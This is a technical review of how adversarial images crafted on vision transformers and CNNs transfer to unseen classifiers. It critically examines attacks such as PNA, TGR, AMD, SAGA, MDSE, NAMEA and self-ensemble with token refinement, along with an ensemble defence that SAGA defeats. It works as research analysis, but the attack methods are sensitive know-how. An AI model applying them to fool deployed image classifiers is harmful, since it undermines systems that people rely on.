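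A branch whose median entry is small can have this much effect for several reasons. The median doesn't reflect the largest entries, which may dominate the sum at a pixel. Where contributions from the value branch nearly cancel, even a small contribution from the attention branch can determine the sign. The difference can also build up as the gradient passes back through twelve blocks.

The eight-path experiment is an intervention, so it establishes that dropping the attention branch improves transfer from this model. It does not show why, because dropping the branch simultaneously reduces the gradient's dependence on the source's attention patterns, removes one of the ways in which patches affect each other, and changes the relative sizes of the token gradients.

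### Do the patches depend on each other too much?

Wei and colleagues suggested that PNA helps partly because it weakens the interaction between patches. The idea comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2020), which treats the parts of a perturbation as players in a cooperative game. The payoff v(S) is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score when only the parts in the set S are present. A part's Shapley value, φ, is the average amount it adds to the payoff when the parts join in random order.

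The interaction between parts i and j is the contribution of the pair, treated as a single player, minus the contributions that each makes when the other is absent:

I(i, j) = φ(i and j together) − [φ(i without j) + φ(j without i)]

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) describes a positive interaction as "1+1>2". If a perturbation has only two parts, and each raises the payoff by 1 alone but together they raise it by 5, their interaction is 5 − (1 + 1) = 3. Pixels that form an edge might behave like this, since the edge disappears when some of them are missing.

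Computing every interaction separately would be far too expensive, but Wang, Ren and colleagues proved that the average over all pairs is much simpler. With n parts, Ω for the full set and ∅ for the empty one, it equals

(1/(n − 1)) × average over i of [v(Ω) − v(Ω without i) − v(i alone) + v(∅)]

They expected strong interactions to indicate overfitting to the source. In their analysis, many-step attacks produce larger average interactions than single-step attacks, and momentum reduces these interactions. This agrees with the usual finding that BIM transfers worse than FGSM and that momentum improves transfer. They then used different attack settings to craft perturbations of equal overall size on two ResNets and two DenseNets. Perturbations with higher interaction transferred less well.

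They followed this correlation with an intervention, an attack called IR that subtracts a penalty for interaction from the usual loss. To reduce computation, IR measures interaction between the cells of a coarse grid instead of between pixels. With DenseNet-201 as the source and Inception-v4 as the target, the success rate rose from 37.6% to 63.0%. Raising the weight of the penalty also raised transfer. These results support the interaction hypothesis for CNNs, though adding the penalty may also change other features of the perturbation.

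All of those source models were CNNs. Wei and colleagues extended the hypothesis to ViTs, where they believed it explained why PNA works. There is some logic to this, because if the attention weights are constant, a head's output is a weighted sum, and changing two tokens together has exactly the sum of their separate effects. But PNA holds the weights constant only when it computes the gradient. The interaction index is measured by running the actual model, where the attention weights still change with the perturbation, so PNA need not produce a perturbation with less interaction.

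Wei and colleagues' own comparison gives the hypothesis little support. Averaged over four transformer sources, IR's success rate was only 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than plain BIM's on each of eight transformer targets, and the difference on four ordinary CNNs ranged from −0.3 to +1.1 points. If interaction were the main obstacle to transfer from ViTs, penalising it directly should help more. However, Wei and colleagues kept settings designed for CNNs and used ten steps rather than the 100 used by Wang, Ren and colleagues, so a better-tuned penalty might still work.

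### Do a few tokens dominate the gradient?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues instead blamed tokens with extreme gradients. They argued that these gradients tend to reflect unstable features of one model, and that they increase the variance of the gradient inside the network, which can leave the attack stuck at a poor maximum. Their method, token gradient regularization (TGR), shrinks the gradients inside each block and deletes those of the most extreme tokens.

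They measured the variance in ViT-B/16 on 100 images under three attacks. VMI, which was designed for CNNs, adjusts the gradient at the image using how the gradient varies nearby. The last two columns of the table below give each attack's average published success rate, in per cent, on seven other transformers and on four ordinary CNNs.

| Attack | Average gradient variance | Other transformers | CNNs |
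|---|---|---|---|
| MI | 38.7 | 49.9 | 29.0 |
| VMI | 19.1 | 62.4 | 41.3 |
| TGR | 4.4 | 69.8 | 42.7 |

The attack with the lowest variance transfers best, but larger drops in variance do not always bring larger gains in transfer. From MI to VMI, the variance halves and success on CNNs rises by 12.3 points. From VMI to TGR, the variance falls more than fourfold, but success on CNNs rises by only 1.4 points.

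Variance also depends on scale, which makes the TGR figure hard to interpret. TGR multiplies the gradients in the attention and feed-forward components by 0.25, and multiplying any set of numbers by 0.25 divides its variance by 16. Some of the drop would therefore occur even if the extreme tokens were no more of a problem than the rest. (Shrinking the whole gradient would not affect a sign-based attack at all. Shrinking it only inside the blocks does, because it gives more influence to the part that travels along the skip connections.)

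Two further experiments give more evidence about the cause. In one, Zhang, Huang and colleagues varied the number of extreme tokens that TGR deletes. Transfer improved when they deleted those at the single highest and lowest positions instead of none, and declined once the number at each end passed three. Deleting the extremes therefore has a benefit beyond that of the shrinking, but the experiment does not show that lower variance is the reason.

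In the other experiment, they applied TGR to one component at a time. Applying it to the attention maps alone raised average success on transformers from 56.2% to 67.4%, while applying it to the feed-forward layers alone, with the same shrinking factor, raised it only to 57.3%. These averages include the source model itself, which slightly reduces the differences. Reducing extreme gradients evidently helps much more in attention than elsewhere. If high variance were a general problem, we would not expect this difference unless most of the harmful variance arose in attention.

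### Are the attention patterns specific to the source?

Wei and colleagues' main explanation for PNA was that the attention branch lets a perturbation exploit properties of attention that other models do not share. Their results for ATA, an attack designed for CNNs that disrupts the image regions most important to the source's prediction, are weak evidence for this. ATA fooled transformers only 1.0% to 3.7% of the time on average, which they attributed to the important regions differing between ViTs. But BIM fooled the same targets 20.5% to 35.3% of the time, so ATA may just be a weak attack on transformers. ATA also finds its regions with Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and these maps are different from the model's attention weights.

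*TESSER* (2025) extends the idea by placing the most specific patterns in the deeper blocks, citing earlier studies. Its attack drops the attention branch only beyond a chosen depth and weakens the other gradients. The attack is based on this hypothesis and does not by itself show that deep attention maps limit transfer.

Experiments that change the attention patterns themselves are more informative. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, crafted adversarial images on a ViT with MI and tested them on seven other models. At each step, they set a randomly selected share of the attention scores to zero before the softmax. As that share grew, transfer success rose and then fell, peaking at a different share for each target model. Success on the source model stayed high until the share reached 0.4.

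They called this dropping attention weights, but a token with a score of zero still receives weight from the softmax. In the two-token head above, setting the second score to zero would raise that token's weight from 0.119 to 0.269. The method therefore rearranges the attention weights more than it removes them.

Liu and colleagues also shuffled the attention patterns among heads while leaving the values in place. Transfer generally improved as they shuffled more layers and heads, but fell when the shuffling became extreme. Both results would be expected if the source model's exact attention patterns encourage overfitting. However, transfer also improved when they randomly disabled neurons in the feed-forward layers, which contain no attention. Random variation may therefore help anywhere in the source model, much as random resizing of the image does.

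*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) came closest to separating the attention patterns from the gradients through them. Its attention map diversification (AMD) method multiplies each attention weight by a random number and then applies the softmax again. For ViT-B, the random numbers lie between −24 and 26. Ren and colleagues argued that such large factors push many of the new weights close to 0 or 1, where the softmax derivative vanishes, so that AMD weakens the attention branch without explicitly removing it.

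This happens only in rows where some token already has a lot of weight. If a row spreads its attention evenly over 197 tokens, each weight is about 0.005, and the new scores all lie between about −0.12 and 0.13. The second softmax then leaves the attention nearly uniform. In either case, AMD replaces much of the pattern the model learned.

Ren and colleagues compared the methods in the same five blocks of ViT-B. Average success was 50.9% with momentum alone, 60.6% with PNA and 80.3% with AMD. PNA already reduces the attention branch in those blocks to exactly zero, so weaker gradients cannot account for AMD's further gain of 19.7 points. Ren and colleagues also concluded that vanishing gradients can help but are not the main reason AMD works. But they chose the five blocks to suit AMD, so the size of its lead over PNA is not a fair measure of the two methods at their best.

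The decomposition suggests why changing the attention patterns might do more than cutting the gradient. The value branch, A(dZ)W_V, still contains the source model's attention weights. PNA treats those weights as constant but still uses them to scale each patch's contribution. AMD changes the weights themselves, so it also affects the value branch. If the patterns are specific to the source model, PNA removes only part of the dependence on them.

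Even so, specific attention patterns are unlikely to be the whole problem. Leaving out the attention maps in those blocks raised success on CNNs only from 50.2% to 58.9%, perhaps because it also discards useful information. Ren and colleagues' second method does not alter the attention maps directly. It slightly reduces each block's current output and adds a share of that block's outputs from previous steps of the attack. It reached 78.4% on transformers and 79.6% on CNNs, against 82.1% and 78.4% for AMD. Reducing the current output also reduces the gradient through each block relative to the skip connections, so some of this gain may again come from weaker gradients through attention, but the same reduction applies to the feed-forward layers.

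## How does the self-attention gradient attack combine transformers with convolutional networks?

If adversarial images made with a ViT fail against CNNs, an attacker can add a CNN's gradient to the ViT's. The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA) of Mahmood and colleagues does this, but it is a white-box attack on an ensemble of the two models. The attacker has the weights of both, and the image has to fool only those two. SAGA would become a transfer attack if the attacker tried the image on a third, unseen model. Mahmood and colleagues did not run that test, so their success rates for SAGA are not comparable with transfer rates.

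### An ensemble as a defence

Since adversarial images transfer poorly between ViTs and CNNs, a defender might keep one of each and pick one at random to classify each image. Mahmood and colleagues tested this defence with ViT-L-16 and BiT-101x3 on the CIFAR sets, and with the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 and BiT-152x4 on ImageNet. They preferred random selection to majority voting, under which an attacker need not fool every model, and to absolute consensus, which rejects any image on which the models disagree, including many clean ones.

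On ImageNet, the defence raises robust accuracy from 0% to 36.85% if the attacker targets only the ViT. MI on the ViT fools that model on every image, and 26.3% of these images also fool the BiT. If the defender picks each model half the time, the attack succeeds (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of the time. This estimate doesn't cover an attacker who has both models and attacks both.

### The blended gradient

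For one CNN and one ViT, each step of SAGA is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(G)

G = w_C · ∇J_C + w_V · φ ⊙ ∇J_V

Here ∇J_C and ∇J_V are the gradients of the CNN's and the ViT's losses at the current image. The attacker chooses the weights w_C and w_V. The map φ, computed from the ViT's attention, has one entry for each pixel value, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. A larger ensemble adds one term for each extra model. With a single CNN of weight 1 and no ViT, the rule is BIM.

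The SAGA formula does not include clipping. Mahmood and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps, each one-twentieth of the perturbation budget. With those settings, SAGA would stay within the budget even without clipping.

SAGA includes the ViT's full gradient in G, including the part through the attention branch that PNA removes. It uses the attention weights a second time, outside the model, to scale the gradient after it has reached the pixels. This scaling therefore doesn't correct any problems that may affect gradients inside the attention layers.

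### Attention rollout

The map comes from attention rollout, an earlier method for estimating how much each input token contributes to each final token. Rollout averages the attention matrices of a block's heads and mixes the average half and half with the identity matrix, which represents the skip connection. It then multiplies the results for all the blocks, with later blocks on the left:

R = ∏ₗ (½Āₗ + ½I)

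Suppose a model has two blocks, a class token and two patches. In both blocks, the class token gives 80% of its attention to the first patch and 20% to the second, while each patch attends only to itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, the class token's row in each block is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Multiplying the two blocks' matrices gives a class token row of (0.25, 0.60, 0.15), so rollout assigns the first patch four times as much influence on the class token as the second.

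Rollout uses only attention weights and ignores the value vectors, so a patch can score highly even if its value vector adds almost nothing to the output. It also gives the skip connection half the weight in every block, regardless of how much the connection actually contributes.

R has a row and a column for every token, so it must be converted to the shape of an image, but Mahmood and colleagues do not describe how. The usual way is to take the class token's row, drop its own entry, arrange the rest in the patch grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Their formula then multiplies the result by the image itself. With pixel values between 0 and 1, this reduces the contribution of the ViT's gradient at dark pixels and removes it where the value is 0. The multiplication makes sense for displaying which parts of a picture a model attends to, but its effect is odd in an attack.

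The printed formula also sums over the heads, although the text beneath it describes an average. *Pelta* (2023), which tests a defence against SAGA on the same CIFAR pair, also defines the map as a sum-product, with 16 heads and 24 blocks. Summing instead of averaging would multiply the map by 16 in every block, or by 16²⁴ ≈ 8 × 10²⁸ in total. The CNN would then have no influence at any pixel where the map was positive, unless the ViT's gradient was almost exactly zero. SAGA's results depend on both models, so the experiments must have used the average or otherwise rescaled the map.

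### What can the map change?

Attention weights, the identity matrix and pixel values are all non-negative, so no entry of φ is negative, and multiplying the ViT's gradient by φ never reverses the gradient's sign. If the attacker used SAGA on a single ViT, φ would leave every step unchanged wherever φ was positive, and the attack would again be BIM.

In a blend, the map matters only where the two gradients disagree in sign. There the ViT determines the direction of the step if

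φ > (w_C · |∇J_C|) / (w_V · |∇J_V|)

Suppose the CNN's gradient at a pixel is −0.6 and the ViT's is +1.0, with equal weights. The pixel then rises only if its map value is above 0.6. A map value of 0.8 gives −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 before the common weight, so the pixel rises, while a map value of 0.2 gives −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4, so it falls. In effect, the map increases the ViT's influence on the patches it attends to, and the CNN has more influence on the rest.

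### How well does it work?

Mahmood and colleagues reported that SAGA had success rates of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet, using 1,000 images from each. It beat two baselines on every dataset. Single MIM is the momentum attack on whichever single model gave the best result, and Basic adds the two gradients without tuned weights or an attention map. The ImageNet figure is doubtful because the detailed results show an average robust accuracy of 12.7%, which implies a success rate of 87.3%.

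These rates are averages over the two models because one model is selected at random. They do not give the share of images that fool both models, but the results for each model set limits on it. If an attack fools one model on 72.7% of images and the other on 75.3%, at least 48.0% must fool both. The table below compares SAGA with MI on the ViT alone. All figures are percentages calculated from the published results.

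| Dataset | MI on the ViT, average | SAGA, average | MI, both fooled (at most) | SAGA, both fooled (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 69.4 | 74.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.7 | 84.4 | 50.0 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet | 63.2 | 87.3 | 26.3 | 74.7 |

Each average for MI takes half of its white-box rate on the ViT and half of its transfer rate to the BiT, as in the estimate of 63.15%. On CIFAR-10, SAGA's average is only 4.6 points higher. Its advantage there is mainly one of balance, since it fools the two models about equally often, whereas MI fools the ViT 94.1% of the time and the BiT 44.7%. On ImageNet the gain is large by either measure, and it refutes the idea that low transfer protects the ensemble from an attacker who has both models. (Against attackers without the weights, the same ensemble did much better.)

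### The weights

SAGA depends heavily on w_V and w_C, which Mahmood and colleagues set by hand for each pair. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Pair | ViT weight | CNN weight | ViT | CNN | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT and BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 94.9 | 0.1 | 47.5 |
| | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 27.3 | 24.7 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT and ResNet-164 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.3 | 38.3 | 22.8 |
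| | 0.01 | 0.99 | 15.1 | 14.8 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT and BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 48.9 | 26.3 |
| | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | 16.7 | 14.5 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet, ViT and BiT | 0.5 | 0.5 | 56.7 | 0.2 | 28.5 |
| | 0.99 | 0.01 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 12.7 |

With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the BiT's gradient overwhelms the ViT's. The attack fools the BiT almost every time and the ViT hardly ever, for an average success rate of 52.5%. MI on the ViT alone would do better, at 69.4%, so a badly weighted blend can be worse than no blend. (The paper's text gives the tuned ViT weight as 0.998, but 0.9998 is probably right, because it adds up to one with 0.0002.)

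The weights have to compensate for differences in the size of the gradients and for the scale of the attention map, so a weight of 0.9998 does not mean that the ViT is 5,000 times as important as the BiT. If rollout's output keeps its original scale, the entries in the class token's row sum to one. With 197 tokens they average about 0.005, so the map shrinks the ViT's gradient about 200-fold. The weights also depend on the CNN's gradient, and the same ViT needs a weight of only 0.01 when ResNet-164 replaces the BiT. An attacker therefore has to tune the weights separately for each pair of models.

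On CIFAR-100, raising the ViT's weight from 0.5 to 0.9985 apparently made the ViT harder to fool and the BiT easier, which is the opposite of what extra weight should do. The two accuracies in the equal-weight row may be in the wrong columns, or that row may come from the Basic attack, without the map, in which case the ViT's gradient would have been much larger to begin with.

### Does the attention map help?

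None of these experiments isolates the effect of the map φ. The Basic attack lacks both the map and the tuned weights, and the table shows that the weights alone could account for a large difference. A fair test would replace φ with a constant and retune the weights, because removing φ while keeping the tuned weights would also change the overall size of the ViT's term. If SAGA still did better with the map, the advantage would have to come from how the map varies across the image.

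The advantage might not be large, for two reasons. A pixel's gradient already reflects how strongly the ViT's loss depends on that pixel, including through attention, so the attention map φ partly counts the same influence twice. The map also doesn't take the CNN into account, so it gives the ViT's gradient more weight on a patch the ViT attends to closely, even if that patch matters more to the CNN.

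### Choosing the weights automatically

*Attacking the Spike* (Xu, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) removed the need to set weights by hand. Its attack, first called Auto-SAGA and later renamed mixed dynamic spiking estimation (MDSE), is designed for ensembles that include spiking neural networks. Neurons in these networks send all-or-nothing pulses instead of continuous values. The threshold that triggers a pulse has no useful derivative, so the attacker must substitute a smooth approximation when computing gradients. MDSE chooses among several such approximations at each step.

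It also gives every model a separate weight for every pixel of every image, and updates the weights as the attack proceeds. The update uses the margin

F = max( z_y − max z_j, 0 ), with j ranging over the wrong classes

where z_y is the model's score for the true class and the z_j are its other scores. F is positive while the model still classifies the image correctly and zero once it does not. The attack adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers F:

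w ← w − r · ∂F/∂w

This derivative depends on how a change in w alters the image. The image depends on w only through sign(G), whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so Xu and colleagues replace that derivative with a smooth, bell-shaped curve, σ · sech²(σG), where σ controls the width. F is flat once it reaches zero, so a model that the image already fools contributes nothing further to the gradient for the weights.

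MDSE keeps the rollout map φ for ViTs and uses a matrix of ones for other models. But in its blended gradient, φ appears only in the product w_V · φ, and w_V can now differ at every pixel. Wherever φ is positive, the weights can reproduce or cancel any pattern in it. The map still affects the starting balance and how fast the weights change, but it no longer limits which blends the attack can reach.

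Xu and colleagues counted a success only when an image fooled both models in a pair. For ViT-L-16 and a spiking ResNet on CIFAR-10, SAGA succeeded on 23.9% of images and MDSE on 96.8%. Over 13 CIFAR-10 pairs, MDSE's success rate was on average about 46 percentage points higher. However, they ran SAGA with both weights fixed at 0.5, the setting that had already failed badly for Mahmood and colleagues. The comparison therefore shows that automatic weights beat untuned ones, but not how much they improve on carefully tuned ones.

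Another of their experiments suggests that SAGA was a weak baseline. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 paired with a spiking ResNet, SAGA reached 26.6% and MDSE 90.4%. An ensemble attack with momentum and input diversity reached 86.6%, although its weights are fixed in advance like SAGA's. Neither model in the pair is a transformer, so SAGA had no attention map to use and weighted the two models' gradients equally.

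Another test measured the effects of MDSE's two parts separately, but only on pairs of spiking networks trained to resist attack. Over six such pairs on CIFAR-10, SAGA's average success rate was 16.9%. Setting the weights automatically, with a single gradient approximation, raised it to 29.9%, and also allowing a choice of approximations raised it to 39.4%. The automatic weights evidently help on their own, but every pair in these experiments includes a spiking network, so the size of the benefit for an ordinary ViT and CNN is unknown.

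*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses expected gradients to adapt Auto-SAGA to defences that randomly transform the image. Like MDSE, the adapted version is a white-box attack on the models in the ensemble.

### Mixed sources against unseen models

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, used a mixed ensemble as the source for a transfer attack on models outside it. Their method, NAMEA, crafts images on two small transformers (ViT-T and DeiT-T) and two CNNs (ResNet-18 and Inception-v3). They tested these images on nine other transformers and eight other CNNs.

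The "attention" in NAMEA's name is a Grad-CAM map rather than a set of self-attention weights. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one layer, weights each by the average gradient of the true class's score with respect to that map, adds them up and sets negative values to zero. It works on both CNNs and ViTs, so NAMEA can compute a map for every source model, while SAGA can compute its rollout map only for the transformer.

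Zou and colleagues started from the idea that ViTs often use the image regions that CNNs neglect, and vice versa. They covered the regions most important to ResNet-18 with noise in 1,000 ImageNet images. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on CNNs but by less than 10% on ViTs. This fits their idea, but ViTs may also cope better with noise. Mahmood and colleagues saw signs of this when they added random noise to one image from each dataset. The noise generally disturbed the ViTs much less than the ResNets.

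Each of NAMEA's ten steps contains two inner runs of 16 smaller steps, and each smaller step uses one randomly chosen source model. The first run attacks the image in the ordinary way. In the second, the attacker finds the pixels where the chosen model's Grad-CAM value is at least 0.6, fills them with random noise and computes the gradient on what remains. The final gradient is

g = g₁ + g₂ ⊙ (1 − M)

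where g₁ and g₂ are the last gradients of the two runs and M is 1 at the pixels that Grad-CAM marked and 0 elsewhere. NAMEA also enlarges gradients in the middle layers of CNNs and shrinks the weaker gradient channels of ViTs.

SAGA adds the gradients of all its models at the same image. In NAMEA's published formulas, g₁ and g₂ both come from whichever model the last inner step selected, and the other models contribute by changing the images at which the attacker computes those gradients. SAGA also uses its attention map to increase the ViT's influence where the ViT attends, while NAMEA uses its maps to add gradients from regions that get little of a model's attention.

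The table gives average success rates in per cent at a budget of 8, half the usual budget. Ens averages the models' predictions, while AdaEA adjusts each model's contribution and filters out disagreements between gradients. SMER attacks the models separately and learns how to weight them, and CSA adds copies of the models saved during training.

| Ensemble attack | Transformers, BIM | CNNs, BIM | Transformers, DI with momentum | CNNs, DI with momentum |
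|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ens | 20.3 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| AdaEA | 30.8 | 41.6 | 54.8 | 63.9 |
| SMER | 32.6 | 38.7 | 72.1 | 78.5 |
| CSA | 32.9 | 42.3 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| NAMEA | 46.7 | 51.0 | 77.5 | 83.7 |

NAMEA leads throughout, but its margin over SMER falls from 12–14 points with BIM to about 5 with input diversity and momentum. Covering part of the image is another way to vary the input, so some of its benefit may overlap with that of random resizing. NAMEA also needs far more computation than Ens, the simplest baseline. Its two runs require 10 × 16 × 2 = 320 gradients per image, not counting Grad-CAM, whereas Ens needs 40 with four models and ten steps.

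Removing the run on neglected regions lowered average success by 9.2 points, and removing the ordinary run lowered it by 7.4. Zou and colleagues also replaced the covered image with a randomly transformed one, which did less well, so the gain does not come only from having a second version of the input. Using the attended regions instead of the neglected ones also did worse, but that comparison is less clean because it filled the rest of the image with zeros instead of noise. With BIM, using noise instead of zeros raised success by about 2.7 points on its own.

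Their explanation, that CNNs and ViTs each cover regions the other misses, has weaker support. It suggests that the second run should work best with a model of the other architecture, but success barely changed whether that model had the same architecture, a different one or a random one. Zou and colleagues attribute this to random selection, which over many inner steps covers the neglected regions of all the models anyway.

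NAMEA's results show that attacks built on a mixed ensemble can transfer well to unseen transformers and CNNs. They provide little evidence about SAGA, because Zou and colleagues did not include it among the six ensemble attacks they compared. Testing SAGA's transfer would require running it on the same four source models, with tuned weights, once with the rollout map and once without.

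## How does self-ensemble use the intermediate blocks, and what does token refinement add?

An ordinary ensemble attack needs several pretrained models, but Naseer and colleagues built an ensemble from the blocks of a single ViT. Their self-ensemble method treats the class token after every block as a separate classifier and attacks all of them at once. Their token refinement method trains extra modules that make the earlier class tokens easier to classify. Both methods change only the loss that the attacker differentiates, so they work with FGSM, PGD, momentum or input diversity.

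### Twelve classifiers in one model

The DeiT models in these experiments have twelve blocks. Let cₖ be the class token after block k, and let g be the last part of the model, which normalises the class token and maps it to one score per class. Self-ensemble applies the same g after each block:

Fₖ(x) = g(cₖ), for k = 1, 2, …, 12

F₁₂ is the original model. The other eleven classifiers need no new weights, because g is already part of the pretrained model.

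This works because of the skip connections. Each block adds something to the class token without changing its length, so the final token is an earlier one plus everything that the later blocks added:

c₁₂ = cₖ + (the additions from blocks k + 1 to 12)

A classifier designed for c₁₂ can therefore accept cₖ as input, though it may not classify it well.

In an ordinary attack, the gradient reaches cₖ only by passing back through all the later blocks. Self-ensemble adds a loss at cₖ, whose gradient passes through only k blocks to reach the pixels. The average path over the twelve losses is 6.5 blocks long instead of 12. If deep attention patterns are the most specific to the source model, as *TESSER* proposes, these shorter paths could help transfer by avoiding some of those patterns. Self-ensemble still uses the full gradient through every block it passes, including the attention branch.

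### From counting errors to adding losses

The objective printed in the paper counts how many of the classifiers get the image wrong:

maximise Σₖ [ argmax Fₖ(x′) ≠ y ], subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The bracket is 1 if classifier k makes an error and 0 otherwise. An attacker cannot follow the gradient of this count, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes a predicted class. The derivative is zero nearly everywhere. The released code instead adds up the cross-entropy losses:

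L(x′) = Σₖ J(Fₖ(x′), y)

The sum of the losses has a useful gradient, but a perturbation with a higher sum can fool fewer classifiers. Suppose there are two classifiers. One perturbation lowers the true class's probability to 0.30 in both, and some other class has 0.50, so both are wrong. The total loss is 1.20 + 1.20 = 2.40. Another perturbation lowers the probability to 0.001 in one classifier but leaves it at 0.60 in the other. This fools only one of them, yet the total loss is 6.91 + 0.51 = 7.42. The attack can therefore increase the total loss by further lowering the true class's probability in a classifier that is already wrong.

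### Why the early blocks add little

Naseer and colleagues measured the accuracy of each intermediate classifier on ImageNet. For all three DeiT models, accuracy was almost zero in blocks 1 to 6 and rose in the later blocks. They attributed this to training, which computes the loss only from the last class token and so doesn't train the earlier tokens to be classifiable by the classification head g.

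Low accuracy does not make the early gradients small. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of the true class. If the final classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.95 and the classifier after block 2 gives it 0.001, the derivatives are −0.05 and −0.999. At the level of the scores, the early classifier has about twenty times as much influence on the first step. (Its influence on the pixels also depends on the normalisation and on the blocks in between.)

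The trouble is the direction of these gradients, which a small example can show. Suppose a class token has three entries, and the classifier takes its "dog" score from the first and its "cat" score from the second. An early block has stored strong evidence of a dog in the third entry, and a later block will copy it to the first. The early token is (0, 0, 2), so both scores are 0 and each class gets a probability of 0.5. If the image shows a dog, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token is

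(−0.5, +0.5, 0)

An attacker who follows this gradient changes the first two entries but not the third, which contains all the evidence. The loss at the early block rises, but the later blocks still use that evidence.

If all twelve losses have equal weight, such gradients can also weaken the attack. If the later classifiers, which work, together contribute +0.2 at some pixel and the early ones −0.3, the sum is −0.1 and the attack moves the pixel the wrong way for the later classifiers. The early gradients may partly cancel one another, since there is little reason for them to point the same way. An attacker could leave out blocks 1 to 6 or give them less weight, but then half the ensemble would contribute little or nothing.

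### How refinement repairs the early tokens

Token refinement makes the early classifiers usable. It gives each intermediate block a module that takes in all the tokens from that block and produces a new class token of the same length. For DeiT-B, where every token has 768 entries, the module works as follows:

1. It arranges the 196 patch tokens in their original 14 by 14 grid, which gives something like a small image with 768 channels.
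2. A convolutional block processes the grid, so that each position can use information from its neighbours.
3. Average pooling reduces the grid to a single vector of 768 entries.
4. A linear layer transforms the class token into another vector of 768 entries.
5. The module adds the two vectors, and the model's own classifier turns the sum into class scores.

In symbols, with Pₖ for the patch tokens after block k,

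c̃ₖ = Wₖcₖ + bₖ + Pool(Convₖ(Pₖ))

The last class token needs no module, because the classifier was trained on it. Training updates only the modules and leaves the pretrained model's weights frozen. Naseer and colleagues trained the modules for one pass through ImageNet, which took less than a day on a single V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017.

In the three-entry example, the linear layer could learn to add the third entry to the first. The scores would then be 2 and 0, and the dog's probability would be 0.881. The gradient with respect to the original token would become

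(−0.119, +0.119, −0.119)

It is smaller than before, but following it now reduces the third entry, which removes the evidence that the later blocks rely on.

The path through the patch tokens may help for a different reason. In an early block, the class token has attended to the patches only a few times, and even a perfect linear layer could recover only the information the class token has collected so far. Pooling takes the information directly from the patches. It also gives the gradient a route back to every patch that does not depend on the class token's attention weights. Each patch has a weight of 1/196 in the pooled average, whereas attention may give nearly all its weight to a handful of patches. The gradient must still pass through the attention in block k and every earlier block before it reaches the pixels.

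The convolutions in token refinement add local filters, the basic component of a CNN, to a source model that otherwise has none after its first layer. Better transfer to CNNs could therefore come partly from the source model's closer resemblance to them, and not only from better use of what the ViT had learned. Comparing the full module with the linear layer alone, and with a version that pools the patches without convolving them, could separate the two effects. If the resemblance mattered, the convolutions would improve transfer more on CNN targets than on transformers.

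### How much does each part contribute?

Naseer and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16, with ten steps for the iterated attacks. The gains from self-ensemble and token refinement are easiest to tell apart in the momentum attacks with DeiT-B as the source model and ResNet-152 as the target.

| Attack on DeiT-B | Fooling rate on ResNet-152 (%) | Gain over the row above (points) |
|---|---|---|
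| Momentum alone | 44.66 | |
| With self-ensemble | 54.30 | 9.64 |
| With self-ensemble and refinement | 70.18 | 15.88 |

Refinement accounts for over three-fifths of the total gain of 25.52 points. Self-ensemble's gain amounts to 482 of the 5,000 images and refinement's to 794, and both are much too large to be due to the choice of images.

Self-ensemble raises DeiT-B almost exactly to the 54.34% that plain momentum reached from a CNN source, MNASNet, and token refinement takes it nearly 16 points higher. The comparison favours DeiT-B, because the CNN attack had no equivalent improvement.

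Self-ensemble is good evidence for Naseer and colleagues' claim that the attack was at fault, not the ViT's features. It uses the same weights as the ordinary attack, so the extra 9.64 points must come from using the model better. The evidence from refinement is less direct because the modules add new weights, trained on a large set of labelled images. The modules receive input only from the frozen blocks, but their convolutions can use the patch tokens to compute features that the original model never computed. The 70.18% is therefore the result of a modified source model as well as a better attack.

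### Where the methods fail to help

The attack does not improve in every setting. When Naseer and colleagues used DeiT-T to attack T2T-24 with momentum and input diversity, their modification lowered the fooling rate from 70.16% to 68.56%. The drop is only 80 images out of 5,000 and might not appear in another sample, but there was still no gain here, compared with 25 points in another setting. Input diversity had already raised the rate by nearly 22 points over momentum alone (48.44%), so there may have been less overfitting left to correct.

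Self-ensemble without refinement also lowered transfer in some cases with Auto-Attack, a suite of four attacks for measuring a model's robustness. Early stopping, the untrained early classifiers, or both could explain this. The standard version of Auto-Attack stops working on an image as soon as one of its attacks fools the source. That is enough for a robustness test, but images usually transfer better when they are pushed well past the source's decision boundary, and an ensemble loss cannot help much if the search ends early. The untrained classifiers may supply errors that are easy to cause but do not carry over to other models.

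The failures of self-ensemble alone matter in practice because it is easy to confuse with self-ensemble plus token refinement. The attack that reached 70.18% used both, so an attacker who only downloads a DeiT and adds up the twelve losses is not reproducing it.

### What the two methods cost

Self-ensemble adds very little computation. The model already computes all twelve class tokens in one forward pass, and a single backward pass gives the gradient of the summed loss. For DeiT-B, the only extra work is applying a layer with 768 inputs and 1,000 outputs eleven more times, which takes about 8 million multiplications, compared with about 17 billion for the forward pass through the blocks. NAMEA, the mixed-ensemble attack of Zou and colleagues, needs 320 gradients for each image, while ten steps of self-ensemble need ten.

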